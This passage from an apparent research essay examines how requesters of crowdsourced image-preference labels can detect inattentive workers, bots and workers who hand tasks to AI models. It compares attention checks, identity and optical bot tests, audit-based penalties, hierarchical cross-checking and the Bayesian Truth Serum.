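Ten repeated questions would have added about a fifth to the average of 47 answers per worker in the keyword study, though each repeat still gives a little more evidence of what that worker likes. Ten repeats would be too many on Rapidata, where the median participant in one test gave three answers.

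Questionnaire researchers already use lenient attention checks. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) repeated some questions and included statements that almost nobody would agree with. It classed respondents as inattentive only if their answers differed by at least two points on more than two occasions, and kept 307 of 339.

### Checking that a worker is a person

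Identity checks make it harder for one operator to run many accounts, but they can fail. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, cites a survey in which people got round the screening and took part repeatedly under different identities. People have also traded Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. One researcher in that article concluded that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English.

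Stricter identity checks require workers to give up some privacy and may exclude those who can't provide the right documents. They also don't establish who answered each question, because a verified person can have an AI model do the work after logging in.

Testing whether a worker is human can be quicker. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) asked 182 managers to find a number hidden in a moving image. All but one succeeded, in an average of 10.7 seconds. Participants in the Columbia eye-tracking study took roughly as long to compare one pair of images. One test per session would therefore add little to a long job but would nearly double a 12.5-second Rapidata session. The test can't stop a person from passing it and then letting a program do the labelling.

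*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in commercial bot protection. Supervised video sessions give much stronger evidence that a person is answering, but they need staff and intrude on workers' privacy. Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort, but in earlier research that the paper cites, up to 24 per cent used it anyway. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected AI use in 8 per cent of participants who did not receive such a request and in none of those who did, although with 50 people in each group the difference could have been due to chance.

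### Paying workers by comparison

Requesters can also try to make careful work pay better than careless work. Suppose looking properly at a picture costs a worker effort worth 2 cents, careless answers are wrong half the time, and she loses 20 cents if the requester checks a wrong answer. Careful work is worth it only if

```
chance of a check × 20 cents × 0.5 > 2 cents
```

The requester must therefore check more than 20 per cent of workers, which means over 200 in a crowd of 1,000 and over 2,000 in a crowd of 10,000. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that the amount of checking must grow in proportion to the crowd under any scheme of this kind.

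They propose arranging workers in levels instead. The requester checks only the workers at the top. Every other worker shares one task with the worker assigned above them and loses money if their answers disagree. Workers need to know their level in advance. The requester's work stays constant as the crowd grows, and the researchers show that answering accurately is every worker's best strategy if the penalties are large enough. But the scheme assumes that each task has an answer someone can verify. With preferences, the penalties would push workers at every level to match the requester's taste.

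Paying workers simply for agreeing with one another has a similar problem. If 70 per cent of people prefer the bright picture, someone who prefers the muted one earns the bonus 30 per cent of the time by answering honestly and 70 per cent by pretending to prefer the bright one. Workers could also all follow a shared rule, such as always choosing the brighter picture, and collect every bonus without reading a prompt. De Alfaro and colleagues cite proofs that schemes based on agreement can pay more for uninformative answers like these than for honest ones.

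The Bayesian Truth Serum is better suited to opinions. Workers give their own answer and predict how other people will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the crowd predicted. If workers expect 20 per cent of people to choose the muted picture and 30 per cent do, those who chose it score well despite being in the minority. In theory, honest answers bring the highest rewards if everyone else is honest too. However, the method adds a second, harder question to every pair, when the first takes only a few seconds to answer.
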